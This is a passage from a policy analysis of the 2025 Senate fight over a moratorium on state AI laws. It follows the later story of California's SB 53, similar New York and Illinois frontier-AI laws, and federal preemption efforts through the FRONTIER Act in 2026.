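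- Echelon Insights polled 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media and found nearly three in five opposed, including half of Republicans, in Public Citizen's summary. Opposition reached 70% on a question that warned of weaker protections for children, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*.
- Morning Consult polled 2,065 registered voters for the industry group TechNet. In TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025), 69% agreed that a "patchwork" of state laws on AI development would entrench big developers and hurt small ones.

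The YouGov question was the most neutral, although it left out the supporters' reasons for a pause. The TechNet result doesn't contradict it, since a voter can dislike a patchwork of state laws and still not want Congress to forbid them for a decade. None of these questions measured how much voters cared, and Lovely thought AI regulation was still a minor issue for most of them.

### From the deal to the vote

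An amendment to strike the moratorium would fail on a tie, so it needed four Republican votes even if all 47 Democrats supported it. By Friday 27 June, four Republicans had spoken out strongly against the moratorium: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn had written to John Thune, the majority leader, asking him to drop the provision. But opponents worried that Thune would restore it in a final package of amendments, which usually gets a party-line vote.

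Blackburn was also the most open to a deal. She had privately offered Cruz a two-year pause that exempted existing state laws, Axios (2025) reported. A deal with her might bring in other votes. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina wanted uniform rules but was waiting to see whether Blackburn and Cruz could resolve their dispute over copyright protections, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025).

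Blackburn and Cruz reached a compromise on a five-year moratorium on Sunday 29 June, on terms closer to Cruz's than to Blackburn's earlier offer. Axios reported that Blackburn dropped her plan to strike the provision and said she was "pleased" that the compromise protected "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". She had agreed partly because she hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer.

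At 9:55 that evening, Bullock and Arnold published their analysis for LawAI, which concluded that the new wording probably did not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday. The same day, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, quoted LawAI, the ACLU and the Writers Guild alongside Bannon and Davis.

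Davis had called Bannon at eight that morning and asked for the first hour of *War Room*, according to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. He told Bannon that the compromise was worse than the original. By Davis's count, 3,000 people then contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. Bannon called Blackburn to promise her his audience's support if she backed out of the deal. At about six that evening, he announced on air that she had, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported it. Two hours later she confirmed that she had backed out, and at nine she filed her own amendment to strike the moratorium, with Cantwell as a cosponsor.

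Blackburn's office later denied that Bannon had persuaded her. On the Senate floor she blamed "problems with the language", which fits LawAI's analysis and Davis's complaint about a loophole equally well. A change in her written statements is weak evidence of Davis's influence. On Sunday she referred to "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", but on Monday she said the provision would let Big Tech exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Davis had complained that the AI companies wanted to "cancel" conservatives, whereas LawAI had written nothing about them.

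Trump might still have saved the provision. Cruz said that the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and its supporters hoped he would endorse it publicly during the night. Davis said he had texted Trump to advise staying neutral, despite pressure from Cruz, Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Trump did not endorse it. By then Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, had joined Blackburn's amendment, and Cruz withdrew the compromise. He blamed "outside interests" and urged the Senate to remove his own provision, which it did at around 4:30 in the morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

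Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He told The Dispatch (*GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*) that state-by-state rules would be a huge mistake because China was not regulating AI province by province. Tillis opposed the wider budget bill and had announced that weekend that he would not run again, so he had less reason than most senators to care how the vote looked.

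### How close it was

Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) quotes a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center who called the vote an "unequivocal rebuke" to the idea of stopping state regulation. The final count supports that reading only if most of the 52 Republicans who voted to strike the moratorium had opposed it, and most had given no sign of that. Cruz himself was among them, as were Thune, who had defended a "light touch" on AI days earlier, and Graham, who had accepted the need for uniformity.

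The outcome depended on one or two votes. Nguyen counted 50 votes for removing the moratorium once Blackburn had joined Hawley, Paul and the Democrats, and 51 with Collins. If Johnson also remained opposed to the moratorium, Blackburn's switch was enough to defeat it. After that, a Republican who voted to keep the moratorium would have defied many of the party's governors without saving it. Cruz acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

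Cruz also claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He was too confident, since Johnson and Collins might have voted against it anyway. The bill also faced an obstacle in the House, where it had first passed by a single vote. Greene had admitted in early June that she voted for it without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and she threatened to vote against the bill if it came back with the moratorium intact.

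### Who won

Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis had defeated the moratorium. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that had lobbied against the moratorium, said that events had "basically" gone as the two men described. His account is somewhat more credible because he could have claimed credit for groups like his own. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America instead credited pressure from a wide range of advocacy groups.

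The two accounts are compatible. LawAI found the flaw in the compromise within hours, and the advocacy groups made sure senators heard about it. Bannon and Davis could then threaten a conservative senator with a backlash from her own voters, which no safety group could do.

Transformer agreed that the safety groups deserved "a lot of credit" but saw the result mainly as a victory for critics of technology companies. Blackburn had accepted a moratorium when she thought it exempted laws protecting children and artists, and turned against it only when she learned it might not. Many of the groups on her side had similar concerns. Transformer therefore thought that a moratorium confined to laws on extreme risks, such as California's vetoed SB 1047, would probably have passed.

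The safety groups' own publicity supports part of this. In its statement on the legislators' letter, Encode mentioned deepfake pornography and fraud but not catastrophic risk. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the idea "tanked" partly because it threatened so many laws that mattered to voters. A narrower ban would have given most of those voters no reason to object. As a separate bill, it might even have attracted some Democrats, since Nancy Pelosi and other national Democrats had opposed SB 1047.

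Nearly every Democrat would probably have opposed even a narrow ban inside Trump's budget bill, though, so Cruz still could have lost no more than three Republican votes. Some populists also feared the dangers that SB 1047 addressed. Greene said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Transformer was probably right that a narrower moratorium would have done better, but it is much less certain that it would have passed.

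Others thought the fight had created a more durable movement. Jason Hausenloy, quoted in Transformer, wrote that the moratorium had awakened "a new, populist coalition" and might prove a major strategic mistake. Thierer saw the same movement and feared that it was determined to destroy the industry. UnHerd (2025) reported that much of the coalition reunited in November 2025, when Republicans tried to put a moratorium into a defense bill.

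In 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing Vermont senator, said that many people on the right shared his concerns about AI. The Jerusalem Post listed power and water use, job losses, surveillance and distrust of big technology companies as the issues that united Sanders's camp and Bannon's, but did not include catastrophic risk.

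## What the fight meant for SB 53 and similar state laws

Less than three months after the Senate removed the moratorium, Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Scott Wiener had written it as a lighter successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 is a frontier developer law, meaning one that puts safety, transparency or reporting duties on developers of the most capable AI models. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and members of Congress have proposed replacing all three with a federal law.

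### SB 53 under each version of the moratorium

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as the law's core requirement. The framework must explain how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers and allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

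The House text would have made these duties unenforceable until July 2035, and none of its exceptions would have covered SB 53. The law doesn't remove legal obstacles to AI, and its penalties are civil, so the House's late exemption for criminal penalties would not have helped. Bullock thinks a court would probably not have considered the law generally applicable either, because it puts new requirements on AI companies in particular. California could have tried to save the whistleblower protections by arguing that they regulate employers, not AI models. Even if a court had agreed, the state could not have required the safety frameworks that employees might want to blow the whistle about.

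The moratorium might not have changed the largest developers' behavior much at first. Twenty AI companies had already committed to publishing a safety framework when they signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. SB 53 is also easy to satisfy. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies by publishing a cursory framework. The moratorium would mainly have taken away California's power to demand incident reports and to fine companies that abandoned their promises.

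The first Senate draft, of 5 June, would have had the same effect as the House text, because it covered every state eligible for BEAD. The 25 June draft left California's position in dispute. Under the 27 June redraft, California could have enforced SB 53 in full unless it took a share of the new $500 million, in which case it would have had to suspend the law for ten years, or for five under the Blackburn–Cruz text. That text's list of protected laws would not have saved SB 53, because it covered subjects such as child online safety and deceptive practices but not catastrophic risk.

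In June 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that both chambers' proposals would curb frontier laws such as New York's RAISE Act. This was true of the House text and the first Senate draft, but by the time the Senate voted, the provision would probably have spared SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because California and New York could afford to turn the money down. The redraft had already removed much of the danger for the groups that cared most about these two laws, provided that Lutnick let states refuse the money and the House accepted the Senate's version.

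### Have the state laws diverged?

The frontier developer laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have so far mostly converged, although supporters of the moratorium had predicted that states would impose conflicting duties on AI developers. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found important overlaps between SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, all of which required published safety protocols. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after last-minute amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Mondaq reported that the negotiations also cut the act's maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of all three laws as substantially identical.

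States also dropped many of the ideas that had alarmed the industry. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. The original RAISE bill required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and only Illinois kept mandatory outside evaluation.

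| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | required | required | required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | optional | optional | yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | no | yes |
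| Ownership filings with the state | no | yes | yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

A developer can obey all three laws at once by using much the same framework everywhere, reporting ordinary incidents within 72 hours and emergencies within 24, and hiring an auditor for Illinois. Frazier and Thierer predicted that companies would need different auditors in different states. That has not happened, because only Illinois requires an audit, but it still could if Michigan passes its bill, which would require one too. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules under the RAISE Act, and those rules could diverge from California's requirements.

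A more immediate problem with the audits is that Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no agency explicit power to define them. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for their business by being lenient. He attributes this to the limits of what a state government can do, not to bad drafting. Those limits are a better argument for federal law than the patchwork of state laws is, at least for frontier models.

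Frontier laws, however, were only a small part of the patchwork of state AI laws. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. Many covered how chatbots interact with children or how employers use AI. States had backed away from broader laws, such as those holding developers responsible for biased systems, but the total number of rules was still growing. Republicans sponsored some of these bills, and Illinois's SB 315 passed almost unanimously. "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent," said its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissing Trump's threats against states that regulate AI.

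### Overriding state laws without Congress

Those threats followed another failure in Congress. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. S&P Global (2025) reported that Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce supported a new moratorium, and cited a technology trade group's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion. That is about fourteen times the whole BEAD program. During the talks, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that a new moratorium would have a realistic chance only if a substantive federal AI policy were attached. The attempt failed. In The New Republic, Wiener compared the push for preemption to *Night of the Living Dead* because "it keeps coming back".

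On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order relied on lawsuits and funding conditions because a president cannot suspend state laws by order. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the part of the program's money that does not pay for building networks. Six months earlier, Cruz had tried to get Congress to attach a similar condition to broadband money. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but it made no such promise about laws on catastrophic risk.

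Colorado was the main test of this approach. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. (ABC News reported in June 2026 that it had found no sign that the White House had taken a state to court, but it seems to have missed this case.) Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

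The lawsuits may have sped up Colorado's revisions, but they were not the only cause. The state's leaders were already considering changes in 2025, and Polis had criticized the patchwork of state laws long before the Justice Department got involved. California, New York and Illinois have not weakened their frontier laws in response to the order. New York and Illinois enacted theirs after Trump had made clear that he opposed state AI laws.

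In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the administration also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override existing and future state laws. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement with a more ambitious legal theory. The proposed statement described a law like Colorado's original act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under implied preemption, a state law gives way because it conflicts with federal law, even though Congress never expressly displaced it.

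EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Either way, courts would decide for themselves whether a conflict existed. The FTC's theory would be especially hard to use against SB 53, because no federal statute yet governs how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still watching for a court ruling on the task force's claims or the FTC's theory.

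### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Congress came closer to writing a standard after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed to do so, and wrote that Mythos was the reason. On 4 June they published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, to get comments before introducing a bill.

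The draft would have created the federal rules that the 2025 moratorium lacked. Its transparency section copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It added regular audits by licensed private organizations and let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which might have required xAI to improve its framework. California's law thus served as a model for the federal draft, whereas an American Enterprise Institute commentary had argued in 2025 that state laws gave Congress an excuse to do nothing.

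In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to maintain or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. General laws and laws on how people deploy or use AI would have survived. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize", and two other California laws, on training data and watermarks, as laws it would "preempt". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself made no such distinction. California would have lost SB 53 for three years, though its attorney general could have enforced the federal replacement.

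For SB 53 alone, this might have been a good trade. The federal version would have been stronger on audits and about equal on incident reports, but weaker on whistleblowers, because it would have protected only employees who reported violations of federal law. Bullock argues that employees also need protection when they report serious dangers that don't break any law.

It was harder to tell how many other laws the draft would displace. Some commentators thought it would reach only the three frontier laws. Bullock doubted that a court would read it so narrowly, since the draft defined "development" to include setting training objectives, training a model and deciding whether it was safe to release. The Future of Privacy Forum used chatbots as an example. A state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but the draft might preempt a law that required the company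 to train or test the model differently before release. Child-safety advocates therefore had reason to worry about the draft, even though it was supposed to deal with frontier risks.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups also objected, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause. Brad Carson of ARI called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Bullock supported the federal rules but called the draft "net-negative as written" because it displaced too many state laws.

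Senator Blackburn, one of the moratorium's most important opponents, has proposed a narrower preemption of state AI laws. According to a summary from her office, her new federal bill would put safety duties on frontier developers and preempt state laws on how they manage catastrophic risk. The preemption provision would override SB 53 but not Tennessee's ELVIS Act. This supports Transformer's view that she would have resisted a moratorium less in 2025 if it had covered only extreme risks, although her bill also includes federal rules.

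### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The bill revises the part of the June draft that concerned the Commerce Department and leaves out the draft's material on education, the workforce and other subjects. Trahan's staff said in *What They're Saying*, published by her office, that they had spent seven weeks narrowing the preemption and improving the auditing and reporting rules.

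All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and notify a new Commerce Department official of any critical safety incident. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The Commerce Secretary could temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. King, who supports the bill, points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research and still fall outside the top tier if it had little revenue.

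Section 9(b) replaced the ban on state laws about AI development. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, protect minors, regulate businesses and people that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, backed the bill because of these limits.

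The effect on SB 53 depends on the word "new". It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, in which case California could keep enforcing SB 53 but could not tighten it. King describes the clause this way. But "new" could also mean any state duty beyond those in the federal law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office suggests this second reading, because it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statutes "the clause is aimed at", and all three already existed or were about to become law when her office wrote it.

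The narrower meaning fits the ordinary sense of the word, and a court would normally give the bill's text more weight than a sponsor's summary. However, that meaning would defeat much of the bill's purpose. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte promised a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but companies would have to follow the federal law and three state laws. Illinois's audits would be a difficult case under either meaning, because the state enacted the requirement in 2026 but it does not begin until 2028. SB 53's whistleblower protections look safer, because whistleblowing is not one of the three areas.

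Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) saw the bill as a threat to existing state laws. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson complained that preemption would start immediately while the federal auditing system would "take years to set up". The revised bill would displace fewer state laws than the June draft, but it dropped the three-year limit, so states would lose the preempted powers permanently unless Congress changed the law.

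Many experts still preferred the new version. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of Encode found it "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. Trahan's office collected these comments for a press release, so they are not a fair sample of opinion, but they show that some leading critics of preemption would accept it in return for strong federal rules. The House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action as of September.

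### Floor preemption after the 2026 elections

Democrats won control of the House in November 2026 and will take over in January. H.R. 9925 will expire with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

The summary proposes floor preemption, in which a federal minimum standard would displace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. This would address Carson's complaint that the June draft turned a floor into a ceiling. It would also deny the moratorium's supporters most of what they wanted, since California could still set stricter rules for companies that operate nationwide. Obernolte had presented the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws, and the November summary came from Trahan alone. Any bill would still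 need Trump's signature and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate.

SB 53 might not survive even this version intact. If a court or agency compared whole laws, it could find SB 53 weaker than a federal law with mandatory audits, and California would lose the entire law. If it compared them provision by provision, California could keep its whistleblower rules, and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer. Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". At the end of November, Trahan had not yet published the text that might settle the question.
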